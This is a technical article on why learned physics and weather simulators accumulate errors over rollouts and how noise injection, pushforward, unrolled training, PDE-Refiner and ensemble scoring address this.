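Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues varied the training noise in tests on goop. Rollouts were most accurate at an intermediate noise level, while one-step accuracy fell as the noise increased. The fall in one-step accuracy did not surprise them, because the one-step test uses clean inputs, and adding noise makes the training inputs less like those in the test.

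They also compared four patterns of noise, all equally strong in the latest velocity. One disturbed only the latest velocity, another added the same noise to all five, and a third drew independent noise for each. The fourth, the random walk, gave the best rollouts. If only the latest velocity is noisy, a network can detect the noise by comparing that velocity with the four clean ones before it, but it has no clean velocities to rely on once a rollout is under way.

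The noise is much larger than GNS's one-step errors. On goop, the mean squared one-step error was 2.91 × 10⁻⁹, so a typical error was about 0.00005 in each direction. The noise in the latest velocity is about 12 times as large. If one-step errors were independent and never faded, about 150 of them would add up to that much. The noisy inputs are therefore more like states from well into a rollout than states from its second step.

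For their longest rollout, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues took a model trained on water falling onto ramps and ran it for 5,000 steps, about eight times the length of the training runs. The test area was 32 times as large as in training, and water kept flowing in until there were 85,000 particles, 34 times as many. They judged their long rollouts mainly by eye and found them plausible over thousands of steps.

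The rollouts stayed realistic, but they did not predict the positions of individual particles accurately. In the standard test on water, which lasts 1,000 steps, the mean squared error was 0.0174, so a typical particle was off by about 0.13 along each axis in a container one unit wide. Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because water is chaotic. But the error in which parts of the container held water, regardless of which particle was where, tended to fall towards the end of the run as the water settled.

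### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small input noise does to training. Take a model f with a single input x and a target t, and add noise ξ with an average of zero and a variance of s². If the noise is small,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x).

Subtracting t, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

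average of [f(x + ξ) − t]² ≈ [f(x) − t]² + s²f′(x)² + s²[f(x) − t]f″(x).

The last term almost disappears by the end of training. A flexible model that fits its data well predicts close to the average target for each x, so the differences f(x) − t nearly cancel. This leaves the ordinary loss plus s²f′(x)². The derivative f′(x) is the model's sensitivity, so training with noise is nearly the same as training without noise and adding a penalty on the squared sensitivity. In a model with many inputs and outputs, the penalty covers the sensitivity of every output to every input.

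The result applies beyond neural networks, but only if the noise is small enough for the approximation to hold. Bishop also pointed out that the penalty could be added directly to the loss instead of using noise.

In Bishop's analysis the noise affects only the input, and the target stays the same. To apply it to a simulator that predicts increments, write the step map as F(x) = x + g(x), where g is the increment from the network, and let x′ be the true next state. The network reads x + ξ, and the designer can choose between two targets for the increment:

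- The corrected target is x′ − (x + ξ). The error is then g(x + ξ) − x′ + x + ξ, which is the same as F(x + ξ) − x′. The whole step map has to reach the true next state from a disturbed input, and the penalty is s²F′(x)².
- The uncorrected target is x′ − x. The error is g(x + ξ) − (x′ − x), and the penalty is s²g′(x)². Since g′ = F′ − 1, this equals s²[F′(x) − 1]².

The corrected target therefore pushes the sensitivity of the step map towards 0, where an old error would vanish in one step. The uncorrected target pushes it towards 1, where an old error would carry over unchanged, so that target discourages the network from amplifying errors but not from preserving them. In GNS, x is the velocity and g is the acceleration, so the correction dampens errors in velocity.

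The penalty is an average over the training data, so sensitivity can remain high in particular states. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) has to assume in its analysis that each step multiplies old errors by a small enough factor, because training with noise doesn't guarantee it. In its experiments, raising the maximum noise level across the tested range lowered the error after ten steps from 23.5 to 18.3 percent.

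### The price of damping

A simple case shows what the corrected target costs. Suppose that a particle coasts without friction, so the true step multiplies its velocity by 1. The velocities in the data have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model multiplies the velocity it reads by a number a. With the corrected target, the expected loss is

(a − 1)² + 0.01a².

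The first term penalizes errors in the motion, and the second penalizes sensitivity. The loss is lowest at a = 1/1.01, or about 0.990, so the model behaves as if there were a little friction. A 1 percent drop in velocity per step is easy to miss in a one-step test, but after 100 steps only 37 percent of the velocity remains.

A larger network would not fix this. If the velocities and the noise are normally distributed, 0.990 times the noisy velocity is the best possible estimate of the true velocity, because an unusually high reading is more likely to contain upward than downward noise. As in Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling, the training method has changed what the ideal model would learn.

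With the uncorrected target, the right acceleration is always zero, so the model learns a = 1, which preserves both the particle's speed and every error. If each step adds an error e, the total after 100 steps is 100e, compared with 64e for the corrected model. In this example, the correction removes about a third of the accumulated error but also almost two thirds of the motion, which is usually not worthwhile.

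The trade is much better where the data hardly vary. If the true step still multiplies by 1 but the data have variance v, the best multiplier is

a = v/(v + s²).

Water can move at many speeds, but the spacing between neighbouring particles changes little, because water is hard to compress. An error that pushes two particles too close together therefore creates an arrangement unlike any in the data. Suppose motion has a standard deviation of 1, spacing has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model treats them separately.

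| Standard deviation of the noise | Motion left after 100 steps | Spacing error left after 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 91% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Training with very weak noise leaves spacing errors almost unchanged, while strong noise removes them immediately but also stops the water. At an intermediate noise level of 0.03, the model removes 90 percent of the remaining spacing error at each step and loses only 9 percent of the motion over 100 steps. Real changes in spacing fade just as quickly as the errors, but they are already small. This would explain why GNS rollouts were best at an intermediate noise level. It is also consistent with the steady fall in one-step accuracy as noise increases, because more noise moves every multiplier further from its true value of 1.

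The example is far simpler than GNS, which takes five velocities and the positions of neighbours as input. This extra information can help the network distinguish noise from real motion, so the noise may harm it less. The example also assumes that a model trained without noise has the correct multiplier of 1 in every direction. In directions where the data hardly vary, training without noise barely constrains the multiplier, and it could well be greater than 1. Noise would then help more than the table suggests.

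### From particles to meshes

*Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) trains a model called MeshGraphNets in the same way, on single steps with noisy inputs and adjusted targets. The model simulates meshes, in which fixed links connect neighbouring points of a cloth, a solid or a fluid.

Whether correcting position conflicts with correcting velocity depends on the system. For water flowing around a cylinder, the network predicts the change in momentum at each point and the program adds it once, so correcting that change can cancel all the input noise. Cloth, like the particles in GNS, has both a position and a velocity, so Pfaff and colleagues balanced the two corrections with a tuned weight.

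Pfaff and colleagues ran one model for 40,000 steps after training it on runs of 400 steps, and they report that rollouts remain stable for thousands of steps. As with GNS, the rollouts stay stable for much longer than they stay accurate. For a flag in the wind, the error was 0.00108 after one step, 0.0926 over 50 steps and 0.139 over all 400. The 50-step error was about 86 times the one-step error, but the 400-step error was only 1.5 times the 50-step error. They attribute this flattening to decoherence, meaning that the simulated flag is no longer in step with the real one, so the error can't grow much further.

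Some networks remained unstable even when trained with noise. Pfaff and colleagues trained a simpler graph network the same way, with noise, but it could not produce stable rollouts of air flowing around a wing. GNS itself became unstable on the flag because its inputs did not include the cloth's resting shape. Without that shape, a network can't detect whether a patch of cloth has stretched, so it can't learn to correct the error.

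### Choosing the noise level

The wrong noise level can cancel the whole benefit of adding noise. *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues, 2026) tested several levels on a simulator of deforming solids.

| Noise level | Rollout error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1903 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2857 |
| 0.002 | 0.0398 |
| 0.02 | 0.1994 |

The best noise level reduced the rollout error by almost 80 percent, but noise ten times as strong gave a slightly higher rollout error than no noise. One-step error rose steadily with the noise, as it had for GNS, so a designer who looked only at one-step error would have chosen no noise. The damping example doesn't explain why the weakest noise also did worse than none, which may be due to chance differences between training runs.

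Some designers keep the original noise level. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used 0.0003 for all their materials, and *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses 0.00067, which matches the noise in the latest velocity of GNS. *Graph Network-based Structural Simulator* (2025), which simulates how structures move, also adds noise to velocities, as GNS does. But a fixed number can't suit every system, because its effect depends on the units and on how much the data vary.

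The damping formula depends only on the ratio of s² to v. Choi and Macedo (2026) used similar reasoning to set the noise when training simulators of collapsing dams and slopes in *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength*. They based the noise on the spread of velocities in the training data, which gave 0.067 metres per second for large slopes and 0.020 for small ones. They kept the random walk and the corrected accelerations.

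Choi and Macedo used the simulator to estimate the strength of the soil in California's Lower San Fernando dam when the dam failed. They adjusted the assumed strength until the simulated soil slid about 53 metres, the distance taken from field observations. A conventional simulator with the same soil properties gave the same distance to within about a metre. The learned simulator ran 700 steps in 57 seconds, while the conventional one took more than an hour. The recipe works for a full-sized dam, but we can't tell from this test how much of the accuracy came from the noise.

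The noise can also be matched to the model's own errors. In *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment*, Garnier, Jeken-Rico and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of blood flow in brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. They set the noise to match the errors of a model trained without it. For a set of standardized arteries that lay mostly in one plane, they used noise of 10 millimetres per second in the two main directions and 1 in the third. For the other arteries, they used 10 in all directions. DART similarly fits its disturbances to the errors of a robot's policy.

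The errors also changed during the heartbeat, because blood enters the artery at different speeds. Garnier and colleagues tried varying the noise to follow them, but the results were similar to those with constant noise, which they kept. One possible reason is that a single network has to handle every phase of the heartbeat. Unless it can recognize the phase and adjust its sensitivity, varying the noise changes little more than the average penalty. (Some later models instead read the noise level as an extra input.)

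Over a full heartbeat of about 80 steps, the simulator's average error inside the bulge was 2.8 millimetres per second on standardized arteries it had not seen in training. On arteries from a real patient, the error was 5.4 millimetres per second, and the simulated blood was sometimes about 10 percent too slow. Garnier and colleagues suggest this happened because blood entered these arteries at rates quite different from those in the training data. Damping from the noise would also make the simulated blood too slow, but the speeds were not too low on another artery they had held out.

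### Unmodified targets and noise-free final training

In *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*, Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026) added noise to the inputs but did not change the targets. Their model simulates only the coarse features of a system, such as the longest waves in a fluid. Known equations describe how these features affect one another, and a neural network supplies the closure term, the effect of the finer detail. They rescaled the network's inputs to a standard range, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005.

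The network supplies only part of each step, so the penalty applies to the sensitivity of that part. Whether an old error fades then depends largely on the known equations. One test system was a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction, which damps many errors anyway. Another was a model of waves without friction, which lacks this damping.

A corrected target would have worked badly here because the time steps are so short. In the viscous fluid, a step lasts 0.0001 units of time. To cancel an error of 0.0005 in one step, the closure term would have to change the state at a rate of 5 per unit of time, when the largest value in the rescaled training data is 1. The true closure term is much smaller, as leaving it out led to average errors of no more than about 13 percent over one unit of time. The network would therefore have learned mostly to cancel noise. The same problem can arise in any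 simulator that predicts rates of change, since halving the time step doubles the rate needed to remove a given error in one step.

Wei and colleagues used clean inputs for the first 10 percent of training, so that the network could learn the basic relationship. They added noise for the next 70 percent and removed it for the last 20 percent, which they describe as a refinement stage. According to Bishop's result, removing the noise also removes the penalty on sensitivity. The last stage can therefore recover some one-step accuracy, but it can also let the sensitivity rise again.

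Wei and colleagues used the same noise schedule to train two kinds of network, one based on Mamba, a recent design for processing sequences, and an older recurrent one. Both learned from runs lasting one unit of time. Over 20 units, from starting waves outside the training range, the Mamba model stayed accurate while the recurrent model's error kept growing. Since the schedule was the same, the difference must have come from the networks.

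## Fluid equations: training on several of the model's own steps

Random noise only imitates a simulator's errors. To train on the real ones, a designer has to run the simulator during training and feed its outputs back in. Much of the research on how to do this concerns partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in both space and time, such as the velocity of a fluid. Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional example, is

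∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + η ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the velocity at position x and time t, and η is the viscosity. The term −u ∂u/∂x makes fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead of it, which can create a shock, where the velocity changes almost abruptly. The viscosity term smooths out differences. A conventional solver divides space into cells and computes the change in each cell over a short time step. A learned solver is a neural network that does the same job after training on a conventional solver's results, usually with fewer cells or longer steps.

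### The pushforward method

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, introduced the pushforward trick, which trains a learned solver on its own one-step errors:

1. Take a true state xₖ₋₁ from the training data.
2. Run the model for one step to get yₖ = F(xₖ₋₁), which differs slightly from the true state xₖ.
3. Treat yₖ as a fixed input and run the model again to get F(yₖ).
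4. Compare F(yₖ) with the true state xₖ₊₁, and adjust the model's parameters to bring the two closer.

The full loss also includes ordinary one-step training. If ℓ measures the error of a prediction, the loss is

ℓ(F(xₖ), xₖ₊₁) + ℓ(F(yₖ), xₖ₊₁).

The second part is the same as training on a noisy input with a corrected target, except that the disturbance, yₖ − xₖ, is the model's own error.

Brandstetter and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation without viscosity, in rollouts of 1,000 steps. They counted a rollout as failed once its average error exceeded 10 percent of the largest true value. Models trained with the pushforward trick lasted far longer than models trained on single steps. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 seemed to do worse than adding none, because it made rollouts more stable but less accurate. But that comparison covers only one noise level,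 and a poorly chosen level can cancel the benefit of noise, as it did for Bazzi and colleagues.

The pushforward trick also helped an existing network, the Fourier Neural Operator. With 100 cells, the network's accumulated error was 11.93 after ordinary training on rollouts and 0.54 after training with the trick. Part of this improvement may come from a second change, which made the network predict several time steps at once. A rollout then needs fewer runs of the network, so errors re-enter the input fewer times.

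### Sending gradients through every step

The main alternative is backpropagation through time, which takes account of how each parameter affects every step of the rollout. For two steps, the final state is z = F(F(x)). If θ is one of the model's parameters and y = F(x), then

dz/dθ = (direct effect of θ on the second step) + F′(y) × (direct effect of θ on the first step).

Backpropagation uses the whole sum, while the pushforward trick drops everything after the plus sign. Scheduled sampling for captions similarly leaves out the effect of the parameters on the sampled word.

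Dropping part of the gradient limits what the model can learn. Suppose that a network can't avoid a small error, but could make it either in the fluid's overall speed or in a fine ripple that viscosity will soon smooth away. The two errors score the same in a one-step test. Training with the full gradient can shift the error into the ripple, where it does less harm later. With the pushforward trick, the model learns only how to respond to an error that has already happened.

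Computing the full gradient takes more memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of every step until it has computed the loss. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the pushforward trick needs only enough memory for one step, however many steps the model has run.

Long rollouts also make the gradient less useful. The first step's contribution is multiplied by the sensitivity of every later step. Over eight steps, a sensitivity of 0.5 shrinks that contribution to 0.008 of its original size, and a sensitivity of 1.5 enlarges it 17 times. Over 100 steps, even a sensitivity of 1.1 enlarges it more than 12,000 times, so a few early errors can dominate the adjustment. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), training on full rollouts had given worse results than training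 on single steps, and several later groups trained their models on only a few steps at a time.

Brandstetter and colleagues found that dropping the gradient seemed to make their solver more stable even with two steps. They weren't sure why, but guessed that the full gradient trains the model to make the first error smaller, so the second step no longer trains it enough on inputs that contain errors.

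### When the true later state is a fair target

The pushforward trick trains the model to predict the true state xₖ₊₁ from the wrong state yₖ. But the real system, starting from yₖ, would reach a different state. The two states are almost the same if the dynamics damp small errors. If the dynamics amplify them, the target xₖ₊₁ is further from the physically correct state than yₖ was from xₖ.

The gap grows when the model takes more steps before the one that counts. Suppose that each step adds an error e, and that the model and the real system both multiply existing errors by a. In a version with K steps, where only the last enters the loss, the gap between the target and the physically correct answer is

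ae(aᴷ⁻¹ − 1)/(a − 1),

or (K − 1)e when a is exactly 1.

| Multiplier a | Gap with 2 steps | Gap with 4 steps | Gap with 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5e | 0.9e | 1.0e |
| 1 | e | 3e | 7e |
| 1.5 | 1.5e | 7.1e | 48e |

The gap never exceeds one ordinary error at a = 0.5, but it reaches 48 ordinary errors after eight steps at a = 1.5. With a gap that large, if the real system can also be in a state like yₖ, the one-step loss pushes the model's output for that state toward one value and the pushforward loss pushes it toward a very different one, so training produces a compromise. This applies to any method that compares a rollout with the true run, including backpropagation through time.

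Burgers' equation was probably a favourable test. When fluid runs into a shock, the details of its earlier motion are lost, and many small errors disappear with them. Such errors are a much bigger problem when predicting turbulence.

### A comparison on turbulent gas

*Small Models, Strong Priors* compares several ways of training on rollouts, using the simulated layer of turbulent gas mentioned earlier. Each one continues the training of a network that has already learned single steps:

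- **Backpropagation** runs the model for 4 or 8 steps and sends gradients through all of them.
- **Causal weighting** does the same but multiplies the loss at each step by exp(−c × S), where S is the sum of the losses at earlier steps and c is a constant. With c = 5, a step has 90 percent of its full weight if S is 0.02, but only 14 percent if S is 0.4. Later steps therefore count for little until the model gets the earlier ones right.
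- **Scheduled sampling** runs for 8 steps and gradually lowers the share of true states among the inputs from 100 to 10 percent. Here the gradients do pass through the model's own predictions.
- **Pushforward** runs for 4 or 8 steps and trains only on the last prediction.

The table gives the median error, where 1 is about the size of the gas's own variation.

| Further training | Step 1 | Steps 2–8 | Steps 9–26 | Steps 27–56 |
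|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.380 | 0.787 | 1.024 |
| Backpropagation, 4 steps | 0.149 | 0.319 | 0.711 | 0.931 |
| Backpropagation, 8 steps | 0.160 | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.897 |
| Causal weighting, c = 0 | 0.159 | 0.319 | 0.640 | 0.877 |
| Causal weighting, c = 1 | 0.158 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.888 |
| Causal weighting, c = 5 | 0.153 | 0.317 | 0.659 | 0.889 |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
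| Pushforward, 4 steps | 0.163 | 0.351 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| Pushforward, 8 steps | 0.185 | 0.371 | 0.678 | 0.966 |

After the first step, every method improved on the original network. With backpropagation, training on 8 steps instead of 4 made later predictions more accurate. With pushforward, the same change raised the one-step error and removed much of the gain in both the earliest and latest parts of the rollout.

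The mismatched target would explain this. The original network's error over steps 2 to 8 was 0.38, so by the eighth step the model's input is quite unlike the true state, yet the model is still trained to predict the true next state. Backpropagation uses the same late targets, but it also trains on the earlier steps, where the targets better match the model's inputs, and it can reduce the errors carried into the later steps.

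The paper chose scheduled sampling because it gave similar rollouts to causal weighting with less harm to one-step predictions. The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. Causal weighting with c = 0 is ordinary backpropagation, yet its error in the last column is 0.02 lower than that of the eight-step version, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The harm to one-step predictions depends on the measure. The median error rose with every method, but the mean squared error rose only with pushforward and fell slightly with all the others.

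*Small Models, Strong Priors* then applied scheduled sampling to eight physical systems, using networks with 1.2 million and 9.5 million parameters. Seven had runs long enough to measure errors between steps 21 and 60. The extra training reduced these errors on six systems with the smaller network but on only four with the larger one. For sound waves in a maze, which are not chaotic, the larger network's error fell from 0.041 to 0.027. For a fluid heated from below, it rose from 1.17 to 1.48, although the forecast was useless either way.

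One possible reason is that the larger network's one-step predictions were usually more accurate to begin with, so it had less to gain. For that network, each update on rollouts also took about nine times as much GPU time as an update on single steps. The estimated total was 145 GPU hours for 50,000 rollout updates per system, compared with 163 hours for 500,000 single-step updates.

### A long run without gradients, then a short one with them

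A designer can combine the two approaches by letting errors build up without computing gradients, then using the full gradient for a few steps. *TRACE*, the sand simulator whose developers found independent noise too unlike the model's correlated errors, uses this method. After training on single steps with noisy inputs, the model starts from a true state and runs for a random number of steps, up to 150, without gradients. It then runs for 12 more steps with gradients, and the loss compares the position of every grain with its position in the true run. Training stores intermediate results for only the last 12 steps, but exposes the model to errors from much later in a rollout. This stage still adds noise, at half the earlier strength in two dimensions.

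The loss switches from accelerations to positions because the recorded accelerations correspond to the true states. A grain that has drifted to the wrong place touches different neighbours, so its recorded acceleration no longer applies.

In two-dimensional tests in a container 0.8 units wide, *TRACE* had an average position error of 0.110, compared with 0.159 for a version of GNS built for the comparison. Its error in the width and height of the final pile was 0.094, compared with 0.333 for GNS. But *TRACE* also tracks how long grains have been in contact, limits friction to physically possible values and pushes overlapping grains apart. No test removes only the training on rollouts, so its share of the gain is unknown.

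Friction brings sand grains to rest, so errors in their velocity die out, but errors in position remain because a grain that stops too far to the left stays there. After a long drift, the position target can therefore require movements that no physical force would cause. In 27 of 30 two-dimensional test runs, the simulated sand settled too early, by about 30 steps on average across the test set, and in the least accurate runs it was not thrown far enough. A model that compromises between incompatible targets could damp the motion in this way, but the input noise could have the same effect.

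### Fine detail and PDE-Refiner

All of these methods assume that a rollout fails because the model predicts poorly from inputs that contain its own errors. *PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) instead examines which errors the model makes. It uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the chaotic test problem on which Ainslie and colleagues measured error growth. The equation's solution is a wavy line, which is a sum of regular waves ranging from long to very short. The long waves contain most of the visible motion, and the shortest have tiny amplitudes.

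Ordinary training on squared error gives little weight to the tiny waves. If one wave has an amplitude of 1 and another 0.001, leaving out the small one adds no more to the squared error than getting the large one wrong by 0.1 percent. Lippe and colleagues found that a network trained this way was accurate only for a narrow band of large waves.

The small waves matter later because the equation's u ∂u/∂x term multiplies waves together. Multiplying a wave with 60 cycles across the domain by one with 61 produces a wave with 121 cycles and another with 1. An error in details too small to see can therefore cause an error in the largest feature of the solution.

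PDE-Refiner corrects each prediction several times before moving on to the next time step:

1. The network reads the previous state and predicts the next one, as an ordinary learned solver would.
2. The program adds random noise to this prediction.
3. The network reads the noisy prediction, the previous state and the number of the correction. It estimates the noise, and the program subtracts the estimate.
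4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with weaker noise each time.

With three corrections, the noise levels for this equation are about 0.077, 0.006 and 0.0004. Each level hides features with amplitudes smaller than the noise and leaves larger ones visible, so the network has to work out the hidden detail again from the previous state. The network predicts the noise on a standard scale, so the loss gives every level equal importance. An error of 0.0004 adds 0.00000016 to an ordinary squared loss, but about 0.8 to this loss at the weakest noise level.

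Lippe and colleagues measured how long rollouts stayed closely correlated with the true solution.

| Method | Accurate time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step training | 75.4 |
| Four times as many parameters | 79.7 |
| Pushforward | 75.4 |
| Loss that weights all frequencies equally | 71.4 |
| A second network that predicts the first one's errors | 75.7 |
| PDE-Refiner, one correction | 89.8 |
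| PDE-Refiner, three corrections | 97.5 |
| PDE-Refiner, eight corrections | 98.3 |

Weighting all frequencies equally made the network less accurate on the large waves, so its rollouts stayed accurate for less time. The second network also focused on the large waves, because they dominate the first network's errors, and it soon overfitted.

The gain was smaller for a two-dimensional turbulent flow, where the time for which predictions stayed accurate rose from 9.7 to 10.7. With three corrections, the network has to be run four times per step, and generating the test runs took 16.5 seconds instead of 4.0.

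### Is this exposure bias?

The network misses this detail even when its input is perfect, so the error is not exposure bias, which comes from unfamiliar inputs. The real dynamics then spread the error to the larger waves, as they would in an exact solver started from the same slightly wrong state, and training can't change that growth.

The experiments mostly support this view. PDE-Refiner always trains with a true previous state, so it does not prepare the network for states from its own rollouts, yet it kept those rollouts accurate for 22 seconds longer. Pushforward, which does prepare the network for such states, had no effect. If errors grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.1 per second, making them about nine times smaller at the start would add 22 seconds, even with no change in how the model responds to them.

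PDE-Refiner's noise might also help by preventing overfitting. With a tenth of the training data, PDE-Refiner did as well as ordinary training with all of it. But preventing overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Lippe and colleagues reduced the grid from 256 points to 32, which removes the short waves from the data, PDE-Refiner did about as well as ordinary training. It did better on finer grids, while the ordinary network did equally well at every resolution. If the noise helped only by preventing overfitting, it should have helped on the coarse grid too.

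Neglected detail can still lead to exposure bias later, since states with the wrong fine structure are unfamiliar to the model. *Thermalizer*, a 2025 paper on chaotic systems, attributes the failure of long rollouts to models operating outside their training data. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to learn which states the real system visits in the long run. The two diagnoses partly concern different failures. Lippe and colleagues measured how long a forecast follows the true solution, while *Thermalizer* is meant to keep a rollout stable, which matters even after the forecast has diverged from that solution.

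Refinement may not be the only way to get these gains. Lippe and colleagues' main comparison did not include backpropagation through several steps, which can in principle teach a network not to neglect details whose loss causes errors later. In a 2026 post about a study of diffusion models for physical simulation, researchers at the Technical University of Munich report that such models predict well over time without special modifications. They add that ordinary networks can match them with "proper unrolling", and that both can produce stable simulators.

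Changing the loss can also help without any rollouts in training. *Small Models, Strong Priors* adds a second loss that compares predictions with the truth separately at coarse and fine scales. On a fluid test, this reduced the larger network's one-step error by 20 percent and its error over four steps by 22 percent. Unlike the equal weighting that Lippe and colleagues tried, it improved accuracy at every scale, perhaps because the ordinary squared loss still kept the large features accurate.

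Fine detail can also make rollouts less stable, according to the same paper. In a chaotic flow, small structures amplify errors fastest, so a network that represents them may be more sensitive to errors than one that works only with coarse blocks. The paper gives this as a possible reason its networks diverged on the fluid heated from below, where small structures dominate the motion. A coarser model would predict the next step less accurately but might stay stable for longer.

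## Weather forecasting: multi-step training and blurred forecasts

The atmosphere is a fluid too, and a learned weather model works much like a learned solver, except that each step covers several hours. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. An early example is Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, as input and predicts how the weather will change over the next six hours. Each state has 227 values, such as the temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points around the globe. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and less than a minute on one AI chip.

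### GraphCast's training schedule

GraphCast first trained on single steps for 300,000 updates. It then trained on its own rollouts for 11,000 more, starting with two steps and adding another every 1,000 updates until it reached 12 steps, which cover three days. The loss compared every step with ERA5, and the gradients passed through the whole rollout. During this second phase, the learning rate was less than a thousandth of its earlier peak.

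Only 3.5 percent of the updates use rollouts, but each of those updates runs the network several times, so together they account for about a fifth of all network runs in training. To fit 12 steps into a chip's memory, Lam and colleagues discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them to calculate the gradient, which slowed training.

Lam and colleagues also compared versions of the model whose training had stopped at different rollout lengths. Versions trained on shorter rollouts tended to be more accurate at short lead times (lead time is how far ahead a forecast applies) and less accurate at long ones. The robot simulator that Singh tested showed the same pattern. Lam and colleagues suggest using several models, each for its own range of lead times.

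The full version of GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was the most accurate single forecast in operation at the time. Part of GraphCast's advantage came from blurring, which lowers the error without adding information to the forecast.

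### Why squared error rewards blurring

Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. The table gives the expected squared error per town.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 40 mm in A, none in B | 800 |
| No rain in either | 800 |
| 20 mm in both | 400 |

Forecasting a weak storm in both towns scores best, even though that outcome can't happen. Forecasting the full storm in one town scores no better than forecasting no storm, because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the rain fell and one where it was forecast.

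The same holds whenever several futures are possible. If the possible values of a quantity have an average μ and a variance V, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

V + (f − μ)².

The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast f equals μ, the mean of the possible futures, and there it equals their variance V. A forecast that picks one of those futures at random, with the right probabilities, has an expected squared error of 2V. A model that produced perfectly realistic weather would therefore have twice the expected squared error of one that produced the average.

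The weather is fairly predictable over six hours, so the average of the possible futures is still sharp. Over three days, a storm might end up in places hundreds of kilometres apart, and averaging the possible futures blurs it. Training on longer rollouts with squared error therefore rewards more blurring. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts had too little detail at short and medium wavelengths, and lost more of it as the lead time increased.

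Blurring is a problem for anyone who needs to know how strong a storm will be. It can also hide tropical cyclones from tracking programs, which look for extremes of pressure and wind. Lam and colleagues adjusted their tracker until it missed about as many cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts as in those of HRES. With the adjusted tracker, GraphCast still located cyclones more accurately than HRES at lead times from 18 hours to almost five days.

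### Separating skill from smoothing

Any forecast can be blurred after it is made, so a fair comparison allows it for both models. Lam and colleagues split the GraphCast and HRES forecasts into waves of different lengths and multiplied each wave by a factor before scoring. They chose the factors that gave the lowest squared error on 2017 weather, then applied them to forecasts for 2018.

Suppose a wave has the same variance, V, in the forecast and in reality, and the two have a correlation of r. Blurring the forecast by multiplying its wave by r then minimizes the expected squared error, lowering it from 2(1 − r)V to (1 − r²)V.

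| Correlation r | Error before blurring | Error after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20V | 0.19V |
| 0.5 | 1.00V | 0.75V |
| 0 | 2.00V | 1.00V |

Blurring makes little difference to waves that the forecast gets nearly right, but it halves the error of waves that are unrelated to the actual weather. The corrected target in the particle simulator shrinks uncertain velocities for the same reason.

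After optimal blurring of both models' forecasts, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0 percent of the combinations, although the gap usually narrowed. Smoothing therefore does not explain most of its lead. It may still explain a little of the lead that remained, since each blurring factor applied to the whole globe, while a network can blur more where the weather is harder to predict.

The same test separates the two effects of training on rollouts. Versions of GraphCast trained on longer rollouts improved less with extra blurring, and mainly at lead times beyond those used in training. This suggests that they had already learned to blur by about the right amount. But they also had lower errors at long lead times after each version's forecasts had been blurred by the best amount for that version, so rollout training had improved the forecasts in other ways too. The test can't show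 whether these versions were less affected by their own errors or made fewer of the errors that matter later, because gradients through the whole rollout train a model to do both.

### Scoring a range of forecasts

Forecasters have long dealt with uncertainty by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. A learned model can do this if it reads random numbers as an extra input, so that each draw gives a different forecast. Squared error would train it to ignore the random numbers and return the average every time. It needs a loss that rewards the right amount of variety, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

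CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model, and E is the average over its forecasts. Lower scores are better. The first term measures how far the forecasts are from the observed value, and the second lowers the score according to how far they are from one another. If a model always gives the same forecast, the score is the absolute error.

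In the two-town example, a forecast of 20 millimetres in both towns has an average CRPS of 20 per town, and so does a forecast of the full storm in A. An ensemble that puts the storm in A in half its forecasts and in B in the other half also has an average error of 20. But two of its forecasts for the same town differ by 20 on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that difference, which gives 20 − 10 = 10. The ensemble gets the best score of the three, and each of its forecasts shows a full-strength storm in one place.

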